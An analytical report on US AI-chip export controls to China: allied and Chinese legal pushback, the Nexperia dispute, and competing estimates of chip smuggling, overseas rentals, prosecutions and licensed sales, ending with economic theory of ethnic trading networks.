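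In their *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982), the European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, argued that "goods and technology do not have any nationality", so an American part or design could not bring a French company under American law. They objected that Washington was pressing European companies into carrying out a trade policy towards Moscow that differed from Europe's own. They added that Congress had passed a law to stop foreign states from using American companies in their boycotts, so Washington was asking Europe to accept treatment that it would not accept itself.

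Some companies received conflicting orders from different governments. The French government told Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to ship its compressors to the Soviet Union. When the company did, the U.S. Commerce Department cut it off from American goods.

A Dutch court dealt with a similar conflict. Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. It then refused to deliver because of the American embargo (Quimbee, *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*), and the French company sued in The Hague. On 17 September 1982, the court ordered Sensor to deliver (*Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*, 1992). It rejected three possible grounds for the American rule: nationality, because Sensor was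 a Dutch company; the protective principle, because American foreign policy aims did not amount to a vital security interest; and effects, because a sale from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union had no direct effect in the United States.

Reagan lifted the pipeline controls that November. This shows that allies can force Washington to retreat, but it is an imperfect precedent for chips. The stated basis of the chip rules is national security, whereas the Europeans stressed in their protest that the Commerce Department had imposed the pipeline controls under its foreign policy powers and had not claimed to be protecting national security. The allies also wanted the gas in 1982, while Japan and the Netherlands now restrict exports of some chip-making equipment themselves.

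### Laws against obeying foreign laws

Governments can respond to foreign rules with a blocking law, which forbids companies to obey them. Britain used one during the pipeline dispute. The European Union adopted its own in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and updated it in 2018 when the United States restored sanctions on Iran. The EU law forbids European companies to comply with a list of American laws, which does not include the chip controls, and lets them sue for their losses. A company that would suffer serious damage by not complying can ask the European Commission for permission to comply.

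A company can try to get round a blocking law by giving a commercial reason for dropping a customer. The EU's highest court made this harder in 2021. If the evidence suggests that a company ended a contract to obey the listed sanctions, the company now has to prove that it had another reason.

China's commerce ministry issued blocking rules in January 2021, and a law against foreign sanctions followed that June. The blocking rules cover foreign laws that unjustifiably stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with third countries. The remote-access rule could easily count as such a law, since it restricts dealings between Chinese developers and data centres in places such as Malaysia. The ministry criticised the rule in similar language on 17 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). It accused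 Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures.

Beijing has also copied the American methods. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements for foreign-made magnets and other goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25%. Like the foreign direct product rule, the controls covered goods that foreign factories made with the controlling country's technology, in this case Chinese rare-earth technology. They also included a 50% ownership test. Beijing suspended the controls the next month in the same truce that suspended the Affiliates Rule. Teter warns that if more countries write rules like these, one product could need permission from several governments.

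China's cabinet added two regulations in April 2026. One lets the justice ministry declare a foreign measure improper and forbid anyone in China to comply with it. Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* explains that foreign companies that help carry out such a measure can be put on a "malicious entity list" and can face frozen assets, fines and trade bans. These penalties can extend to any company that a listed party "actually controls", with no fixed ownership threshold. Chinese companies can also seek damages in court from anyone who harms them by complying with such a measure.

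The other regulation concerns supply chains. Under it, a foreign company that ends a contract to comply with foreign sanctions could face an investigation and countermeasures, according to Mondaq's *Two Regulations, One Direction*. The regulation also restricts gathering information about supply chains in China when doing so breaks other Chinese laws. It does not ban ordinary customer checks, but it makes them riskier for a chip supplier required by American rules to ask who owns a Chinese customer.

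Chinese authorities have begun to use these powers. On 2 May 2026 the commerce ministry issued its first order under the 2021 blocking rules, telling companies not to comply with American sanctions on five Chinese firms. Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026) reports that the justice ministry has used the April regulation against two European Union investigations, one into the security equipment maker Nuctech and one into a takeover by the online retailer JD.com. In August, China barred six American organisations from dealings with anyone in China for supporting American sanctions over Xinjiang, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026).

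An operator in Johor could face conflicting demands from American and Chinese law. Suppose it rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer and keeps an office and bank accounts in Shanghai. American rules require it to get a licence by 17 February 2027 or cut the developer back below the threshold. If the Chinese justice ministry declared the American rule improper, the developer could sue the operator for complying, and Beijing could freeze the Shanghai accounts. If the operator carried on without a licence, it could lose its supply of American chips. An operator with no property or business in China would face much less risk from Beijing.

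China's own conduct makes its complaint about "long-arm jurisdiction" less convincing as a matter of principle. The April regulation also claims authority over conduct abroad with a "sufficient nexus" to China, according to People's Daily's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). When the American company Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, the commerce ministry said in January 2026 that the sale needed investigation under Chinese export control law. Xue Gong of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, thinks such cases will make Southeast Asian governments and businesses more cautious about Chinese technology. Critics of the American rules predict the same reaction to American technology.

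### Nexperia and contradictory court orders

A conflict of this kind has divided Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and electronics. BIS put its Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule would have restricted Nexperia too. The Dutch government intervened in the company on 30 September 2025, the day after that rule took effect, and said it wanted to stop Nexperia from moving operations to China. Beijing banned exports of Nexperia chips packaged in Dongguan, in southern China, which left carmakers short of parts. Both governments later reversed their measures, but a Dutch court had already taken control away from Wingtech, and the company remains split along national lines, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*.

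Wingtech then sued in China. China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports that it is claiming 8 billion yuan, more than $1 billion, from Nexperia and others for allegedly carrying out "discriminatory restrictive measures" imposed by the Dutch side. On this theory, Nexperia did wrong by following Dutch orders in the Netherlands. China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026) reports that a Chinese court froze 2.14 billion yuan in assets belonging to Nexperia and the equipment maker ITEC.

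In November 2026 the Dutch and Chinese legal systems clashed directly. A court in Amsterdam barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily business and ordered it to withdraw certain claims in China, according to Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan*. Wingtech faces penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. The company replied that the ruling has no effect in China and that anyone who helps break the Chinese courts' orders may be liable there, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*.

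The same month, a court in Dongguan barred six parties from selling, transferring or diluting shares in Nexperia and its subsidiaries. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* also describes a proposal by managers appointed by the Dutch court for outside investors to take majority control of Nexperia's operations outside China. Any of the six parties that helped carry out this plan could break the Dongguan order. This account relies on Wingtech's own filings. Wingtech plans to appeal the Amsterdam ruling.

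Defenders of American controls can reply that if the United States gave way in such conflicts, China could end any restriction by passing a law that penalizes companies for complying with it. They can also hope to avoid conflicts by persuading host governments to adopt the same rules, so that a company in Singapore or the Netherlands would only be obeying its own government. But that would not fully protect the company, because Nexperia got into trouble in China over measures taken by its own government and courts.

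### The argument from lost markets

Chip companies mostly oppose wide controls because they expect such controls to backfire. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, was the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls on China, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Huang argued that the controls drive Chinese customers to companies such as Huawei, which can spend the extra income on better chips. A company that spends a fifth of its revenue on research has $2 billion less for research for every $10 billion in sales it loses.

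Software could make the loss permanent. Developers write AI programs with tools made for particular chips, and Nvidia's tools are the most widely used. Huang often pointed out that about half the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they have to write programs for Huawei's chips instead, Huawei's tools will improve, and the company will find it easier to sell its chips abroad. On this view, the remote-access rule is a mistake, because renting chips in Malaysia kept Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia while the hardware stayed outside China.

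Teter shares Kevin Wolf's worry that foreign companies will drop American technology for fear of the next rule, even if their own products are low-risk.

An unpredictable rule can drive buyers away from American equipment even if it never affects most of them. Suppose a company can buy American equipment for $10 million or a foreign equivalent for $11 million. If it sees a 10% chance that a new American rule will cost it $5 million in lost business, the expected loss is $500,000, and the American equipment is still the better deal. If the chance rises to 30%, the expected loss is $1.5 million, and the foreign equipment is the better deal.

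Host countries also bear some of the cost. On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS released the remote-access rule, shares in two Malaysian companies with data-centre business fell by nearly 20%, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit in data-centre investment since 2021. The one-day fall reflects investors' fears and does not measure how much business the country will lose.

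Critics also argue that better software makes hardware limits less useful. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) found in *Whack-a-Chip* that the Chinese company Tencent had trained a leading open model, Hunyuan-Large, on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that American rules allowed in China at the time. Tencent used methods that reduce the computing a model needs, such as activating only part of the model for each piece of text and calculating with shorter numbers. But the same methods help developers with better chips even more. *Whack-a-Chip* also found that Tencent had used restricted chips for other models, so software was not a complete substitute.

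In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, a foreign ministry spokesman accuses Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, while Chinese experts predict that the remote-access rule will hurt American sales without slowing Chinese AI. These criticisms are in tension, but both could be partly true if the rule hampers China now and China finds substitutes later.

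Supporters of the controls reply, as Moolenaar did about lithography machines, that Beijing would build its own industry anyway. They add that Nvidia can sell elsewhere what it does not sell to China, because factories cannot make enough leading chips to meet demand. This second argument would no longer hold if the shortage ended.

The danger that buyers will avoid American products depends mainly on what else they can buy. In the example above, if the foreign equivalent cost $20 million instead of $11 million, even a guaranteed loss of $5 million would not make the company switch. For now, the buyer of a leading AI chip is closer to this position than the buyer of an ordinary sensor or hard drive. The lost-markets argument is therefore strongest against the rules that cover almost any product, which Teter also considers the hardest to defend in law.

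## Disputed question: how many chips reach Chinese users, and by which routes?

How far American law should reach depends partly on how much computing power Chinese users already get in spite of it. Rules that anger allies and drive customers away from American companies are hard to justify if very little gets through. The most detailed public study, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), gives a central estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025. If that is right, the controls on ordinary shipments let through a large amount of computing power, not counting the chips that Chinese companies use in other countries.

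Public debate often merges four flows that the law treats differently.

| Flow | Legal position | Best figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware smuggled into China | Illegal since October 2022 | 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Model based on court cases and press reports |
| Hardware that Chinese-owned firms buy for use abroad | No licence needed until November 2023, needed since | No reliable total | Scattered company and customs records |
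| Computing power rented abroad | Mostly lawful until 19 November 2026; large rentals now need a licence | An uncertain share of about 9 million H100-equivalents | Chip sales, minus chips that are not for rent |
| Licensed sales to China | Case-by-case review since January 2026 | 879,868 chips approved from December 2025 to May 2026, few of them delivered | Government licence records |

Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents because their speeds differ so much. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Nvidia's older A100 counts as about 0.3 and its newer B200 as about 2.3. The H200 counts as 1, although its faster memory makes it better than an H100 for many tasks.

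### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

Nobody outside government seems to have a reliable total for the chips that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries have bought, because customs forms list the importer, not its ultimate parent company. The BIS guidance of May 2026, which confirmed that such purchases need a licence, is unlikely to improve the records because, as FDD points out, it adds no requirement that chip producers check whether their orders end up with Chinese subsidiaries in other countries.

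Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company under American investigation, made the largest purchases in dispute, importing $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit research group, thinks the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China. The imports belong in this category only if Megaspeed has a Chinese parent company.

Rentals are even harder to count. Fortune (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. If they only rented the chips, they probably broke no American rule at the time.

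*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an online analysis from 2026, estimates how much computing power is available to rent. It starts from about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not provide cloud services leaves about 16 million. Also subtracting the computing power that cloud companies have set aside for leading American AI developers leaves about 9 million. Some of that is presumably inside the United States, where the remote-access rule does not apply.

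Each 1% of this pool equals 90,000 H100-equivalents. If Chinese customers rent a little over 7% of it, they get as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 provide, according to Epoch AI's central estimate.

Cloud companies do not usually disclose what their Chinese customers rent, but some contracts have become public. Exame's *Unidade da Alibaba aparece em acordos de US$ 13,3 bi* (2026) describes internal Megaspeed records that Reuters examined. They list a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba as a customer for computing power, with contract amendments worth $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion. The records include overlapping deals, so adding the two amounts could count some systems twice. Alibaba has denied that the subsidiary ever diverted chips in breach of American rules.

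### What American prosecutors have charged

Criminal cases give the most detailed evidence of smuggling. These three show how widely they vary in size.

| Case | Alleged quantity or value | Transit country | Were the accused US persons? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro-related indictment, March 2026 | About $2.5 billion of servers | Unnamed, in Southeast Asia | One probably, two probably not | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
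| Greg Lui, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | Probably | Arrested on 1 October 2026; charges unproven |
| Janford Realtor, Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported | Malaysia | Two US citizens and two Chinese nationals | Charges pending when last reported, in November 2025 |

The "probably" entries are inferences from where the accused lived or worked.

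In the Super Micro-related case, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers and that others repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Prosecutors give a firm minimum for diversion only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China. They say most of the rest also went there, because the company had no capacity to store or use so many servers.

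Ting-Wei Sun, a Taiwanese contractor whom prosecutors call the scheme's "fixer", pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and obstructing justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His sentencing is due in September 2027. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, is a fugitive.

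Super Micro itself is not a defendant. In August 2026 it said an independent review had found that its current senior managers did not know about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

Sun's plea is strong evidence that there was a conspiracy. It does not establish that all $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, faces one count each of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that the alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024. According to the indictment, as described in Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, one order of 27 H100 servers, worth about $7.6 million, went to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer based in China. At that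 price, about $281,000 per server, $300 million would buy nearly 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips if each held eight.

The Florida case is much smaller. The 400 A100s allegedly left in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025, and law enforcement stopped two more shipments, according to The Straits Times' *US accuses four of smuggling advanced Nvidia chips to China*. A100s are slow by current standards, so 400 of them equal only 126 H100s. Epoch AI converts the alleged Super Micro purchases to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, more than a thousand times as much. Because cases vary so much in size, the number of prosecutions is a very poor guide to the volume of smuggling.

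### Tenders and shipping records

Unlike prosecutors, who start with a suspect, C4ADS searched public records for the chips themselves. Its September 2026 study used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company ownership records.

Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip. The chips were small items in contracts worth millions of dollars, and the institutions bought them through companies without recognised credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry, according to C4ADS.

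The trade data show 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is slightly less than the value of one server in the Lui case.

Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* adds that one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025. Those trades seem to be part of the $13.4 million and, if so, make up nearly two-thirds of the recorded value. Some high-value entries also had suspiciously round prices, or no weight or insurance cost.

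Some chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam, possibly for an innocent reason, since Vietnam has chip-testing plants. This kind of route is legal only if the exporter has a licence, although Tom's Hardware calls it "technically legal".

At $30,000 a chip, the two sets of records together account for only about 500 chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the real volume. The procurement search covered about six months, and both searches could find a chip only if the paperwork named it. A buyer that described its purchase as "computing equipment" would not appear, nor would a private company that does not publish its tenders.

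Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because smugglers have good reason to mislead customs officers in Malaysia but less reason to mislead those in China, where Epoch AI says it is legal to sell the chips.

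If the missing $3.2 billion bought the same mix of chips as in the Super Micro case, it paid for about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But part of the gap has innocent explanations. China generally records where goods were made, while an exporting country records where the exporter says they are going. If a factory in Malaysia sends a server to China through Singapore, China may count it as Malaysian and Malaysia may count it as an export to Singapore. Tom's Hardware notes that the product codes cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops.

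### Estimating what nobody caught

To estimate total smuggling, researchers have to guess how much of it left no public trace. CNAS (2025), the Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range from roughly 20,000 to 800,000. As one check, it looked at three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who gave their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

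Epoch AI's April 2026 study contains two separate calculations for 2024 and 2025. One counts chips leaving the legal supply chain, using twelve alleged cases from indictments and news reports. These add up to about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. The allegations about Super Micro servers and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of that computing power.

Epoch AI then reduces the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers got there, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips that seem to be missing from Megaspeed's data centres. It also subtracts about 20% for inaccurate reporting. It then divides the result by the share of smuggling that it estimates investigators and journalists have detected, about 25%.

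A simplified version with middle values looks like this, with the other ten cases at about 30,000:

(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's own simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each input, gives a median of 530,000. The simplified version is close enough to show how much each assumption matters.

| Assumption changed | Estimated total (H100-equivalents) |
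|---|---|
| None | 610,000 |
| 10% of smuggling detected | 1.5 million |
| 50% detected | 310,000 |
| 80% detected | 190,000 |
| No Megaspeed chips reached China | 430,000 |
| Only $510 million of Super Micro servers reached China | 370,000 |

The detection rate matters most and has the weakest basis. Epoch AI took it partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where authorities detect about 25% and 33% of offences respectively. It argues that chip smuggling resembles financial crime more than drug smuggling, because catching one company can expose all its earlier deals. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI also gives the top of its range as 80% in one place and 60% in another.

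The other calculation starts with the dealers who sell smuggled chips inside China. American newspapers found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. If 75 dealers each sold 1,600 chips that year, both figures being roughly the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, they sold 120,000 chips altogether. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, so the total would be about 146,000.

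The total for 2024 also depends heavily on how many chips a dealer sells in a year, which Epoch AI puts at between 204 and 12,000. Many sellers told the *Wall Street Journal* that they handled dozens of chips a month. If the average were 40 a month, the total would fall from 146,000 to about 44,000.

Over both years, the dealer calculation gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI blends the two results into a central estimate of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than either original range because averaging lets errors cancel out. But that works only if the errors are independent, and the two calculations share some evidence. Five of the twelve cases appear in both, and servers that the *Financial Times* found on sale in China in 2025 may have come from the alleged Super Micro scheme. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the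 blended range.

Agreement with earlier studies is also weaker support than it seems, because the estimates draw on the same source. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, but it took its 2024 figure from CNAS and projected 2025 from that. Epoch AI also took its ranges for the number of dealers and their sales in 2024 from CNAS.

Much of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about which chips smugglers carried. For 2025, Epoch AI's chip count is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of computing power is 54% higher. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were from the fast Blackwell generation.

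The smuggling estimates lead to very different conclusions about the controls. Epoch AI's figures suggest that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production. Smuggled chips would then make up about a fifth of China's total at the bottom of the range, a third at the central estimate and well over half at the top.

According to Outlook India, the technology news site *The Information* has since alleged that a network of companies in China and Singapore moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify this. If the allegation is true, it involves more chips than all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined. It would not necessarily raise the estimated total, though, because Epoch AI had already assumed that three-quarters of smuggling was undetected, and these chips could be part of that share.

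### Licensed sales

American companies have also sold AI chips to China legally. From 2024 until April 2025, Nvidia could sell the weaker H20 there. Epoch AI puts these sales at almost $18 billion, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Washington then required a licence for the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over the following three months.

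In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let more powerful chips go to China. The next month BIS published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that allows case-by-case approval for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are within both limits.

Licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the 2018 export control act to publish details of them. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The committee also alleges that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible smuggling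 fronts to handle the sales.

The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four as companies with alleged military links. Together they account for 31% of the approved chips.

An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, and a chip at the limit of 21,000 TPP counts as about 1.3, so the approved chips would provide between 880,000 and 1.17 million H100-equivalents. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, BIS had approved more computing power for China within six months than smugglers had brought in over two years.

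Very few of the licensed chips seem to have arrived. Licence records list the large orders as "not shipped", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that by May 2026 about ten companies had permission to buy H200s but none had received any. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number of licences, according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026). Nvidia has since said it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

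Part of the reason is that Beijing discourages Chinese companies from buying American AI chips, though it has made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware. The US approvals are good evidence of which sales Washington was willing to allow, but not of how many chips Chinese companies have.

The licences could still reduce smuggling. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a company that can buy H200s legally has less reason to pay a smuggler. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington first lifted the H20 restrictions in July 2025. Beijing then restricted H20 imports, and it is unclear whether smuggling recovered.

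### Why prosecutions, customs records and models disagree

Prosecutors count only what they can connect to a particular defendant, and often do so years later. Lui's alleged shipments ended in 2024 but became public in October 2026, five months after Epoch AI published its list of cases. Defendants have admitted to even smaller amounts. One plea deal, in a case involving the company Hao Global, covers 1,776 chips believed to have reached China.

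Customs officers record what traders declare, usually a dollar value, which is a poor measure of computing power. The $18 billion of H20s provided about 220,000 H100-equivalents, while the alleged $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers would provide about 141,000. That is more than four times the peak speed per dollar, but the comparison understates the H20, whose fast memory makes it good at running trained models.

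Models give larger totals because they are meant to include all the chips that prosecutors and customs officers missed. Their results depend heavily on numbers that nobody has observed, such as the detection rate.

The counts also cover chips at different stages, so adding them together could count the same chip more than once. Suppose a company in Malaysia buys a server using false papers, a trader takes it to Shenzhen, and a dealer there advertises it online. Prosecutors could include it in the value of the company's purchases, Chinese customs could record it as an import, and CNAS could count it as stock for sale.

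None of these methods picks up rented chips, because a rental involves no customs entry, no dealer and usually no crime to prosecute.

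## Disputed question: what overseas Chinese business networks add

Chip smuggling often requires people to trust each other with large sums. A buyer in Shenzhen may pay a trader in Kuala Lumpur hundreds of thousands of dollars before seeing a server, and can't easily sue if it never arrives. One explanation is that such deals work because many of the people involved share a language, relatives or a reputation in the same overseas Chinese business circles. The rival explanation is that smuggled chips sell for so much, and officials check so little, that the trade would exist whoever the middlemen were.

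If price and weak checks are the main reasons chips get past export controls, watching Chinese-owned firms will just move the business to other traders. But breaking up a few tight groups could do lasting damage to the trade if it depends mainly on personal ties.

### Keeping a bargain without a court

The economist Janet Landa set out to explain why, in Singapore and West Malaysia in 1969, Chinese middlemen from one dialect group, the Hokkien, dominated the marketing of rubber from small Malay producers. Her article *A Theory of the Ethnically Homogeneous Middleman Group* (Landa 2016, first published in 1981) presents such a group as an alternative to contract law. Landa (2017) describes contract enforcement as a "club good", a service that members provide cheaply for each other. Wickström and Landa, in *Interethnic relations, informal trading networks, and social integration*, add that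 these groups are common in poorer countries where the legal system for enforcing contracts is undeveloped.

*Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif 1993) develops a similar theory from the letters of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Cairo would send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could underreport the sale price and keep the difference. Greif argues that the merchants prevented this by hiring only other Maghribis and refusing to hire anyone who had cheated one of them. Each merchant had a selfish reason to join the boycott, because a known cheat had less future business to lose and would have needed higher pay to stay honest.

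Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) dispute this history in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*. They point out that the Maghribis also used Jewish and Muslim courts, signed formal partnerships and did business with outsiders, and they found no example in Greif's evidence of a whole group punishing a cheat. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied with the case of Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. Abūn complained in a letter that nobody would go into business with him. The two sides also disagree about whether the "court" where the rumour spread was a court of law or a reception hall.

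In the published version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders had a network of trusted associates that helped enforce contracts. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether such a network can support a large trade without courts. That doubt is serious for chip smugglers, who have to operate without courts.

### When honesty pays

A trader who expects more business later has a reason not to cheat now. Let d be the weight that the trader gives to the next deal compared with today's, a number between 0 and 1. It is lower if the trader is impatient or thinks the next deal may never happen. The next deal is then worth d times its profit, the one after that d² times its profit, and so on. Adding these up gives the condition for honest dealing:

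gain from cheating once ≤ d/(1 − d) × profit per later deal

If d is 0.9, all the future deals together are worth nine times the profit on one of them.

Suppose a buyer pays a trader $280,000 in advance for a server, and the trader makes $20,000 by delivering it. Keeping the money without delivering would bring in $260,000 more. Future deals with the buyer are worth 9 × $20,000 = $180,000, so the trader cheats. If the sale were lawful and the buyer had a 50% chance of recovering the money in court, the expected gain from cheating would fall by $140,000 to $120,000. That is less than the future deals are worth, so the trader would deliver the server.

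The table adds other situations. All the numbers are invented, though the server price is close to the one in the Lui indictment.

| Situation | Gain from cheating once | Value of future deals | Does the trader deliver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful sale, one buyer, courts available | $120,000 | $180,000 | Yes |
| Illegal sale, one buyer | $260,000 | $180,000 | No |
| Illegal sale, two buyers who warn each other | $260,000 | $360,000 | Yes |
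| Same two buyers, d falls to 0.85 | $260,000 | $227,000 | No |
| Illegal sale, one buyer who pays 50% more | $370,000 | $450,000 | Yes |

The third row shows the theory of Landa and Greif in its simplest form. The trader deals regularly with two buyers who know each other, and cheating one means losing both. This assumes that the trader never holds both buyers' money at once. Because illegal traders cannot enforce a deal in court, belonging to a group like this can determine whether a deal happens.

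In the fourth row, officials have made arrests more likely, so the trader is less sure of future business and the arrangement collapses. A reward for informants could also make it collapse. In the third row, the trader's future business is worth $100,000 more than the gain from cheating, so a reward above that amount for turning in the buyer would make betrayal more profitable than continued business.

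The last row best supports the rival explanation. The buyer pays $420,000, 50 percent above the normal price. The trader's profit rises to $50,000, and other middlemen take the rest of the extra money. The trader could now steal more, but future deals have become so valuable that the trader delivers anyway, even without a shared language or family ties. Real buyers reportedly pay one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips, so price alone could sustain many of these deals.

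Any buyer and seller can also avoid the problem by exchanging the server and the money at the same time, or by using a middleman they both trust.

Group punishment also needs fast and accurate news, as Edwards and Ogilvie stress. This is harder in an illegal trade, because a smuggler who complains about being cheated also admits to smuggling. The group therefore has to be small enough for members to talk safely. The Chinese diaspora has about 65 million people, according to a figure in *The Trade Facilitation Impact of the Chinese Diaspora* (Martinez-Zarzoso and Rudolf, 2020). A third-generation Malaysian businesswoman and an engineer who left Beijing last year both belong to it, but they may not know anyone in common. Even Landa's rubber dealers came from one dialect group. In this theory, traders stay honest because they belong to a circle of people who know each other, and shared ancestry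 is at most a rough sign of such a circle.

### How much ethnic ties increase lawful trade

*Ethnic Chinese Networks in International Trade* (Rauch and Trindade, 2002) is the best-known statistical study of these ties. It used trade among 63 countries in 1980 and 1990 to test whether countries with larger ethnic Chinese populations traded more than a "gravity model" predicted. Such a model predicts how much two countries trade from the size of their economies, the distance between them and factors such as a common language.

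They measured each link by multiplying the ethnic Chinese shares of the two countries' populations, which gives the chance that two people picked at random, one from each country, are both ethnic Chinese. If the shares are 30% and 10%, that chance is 0.03.

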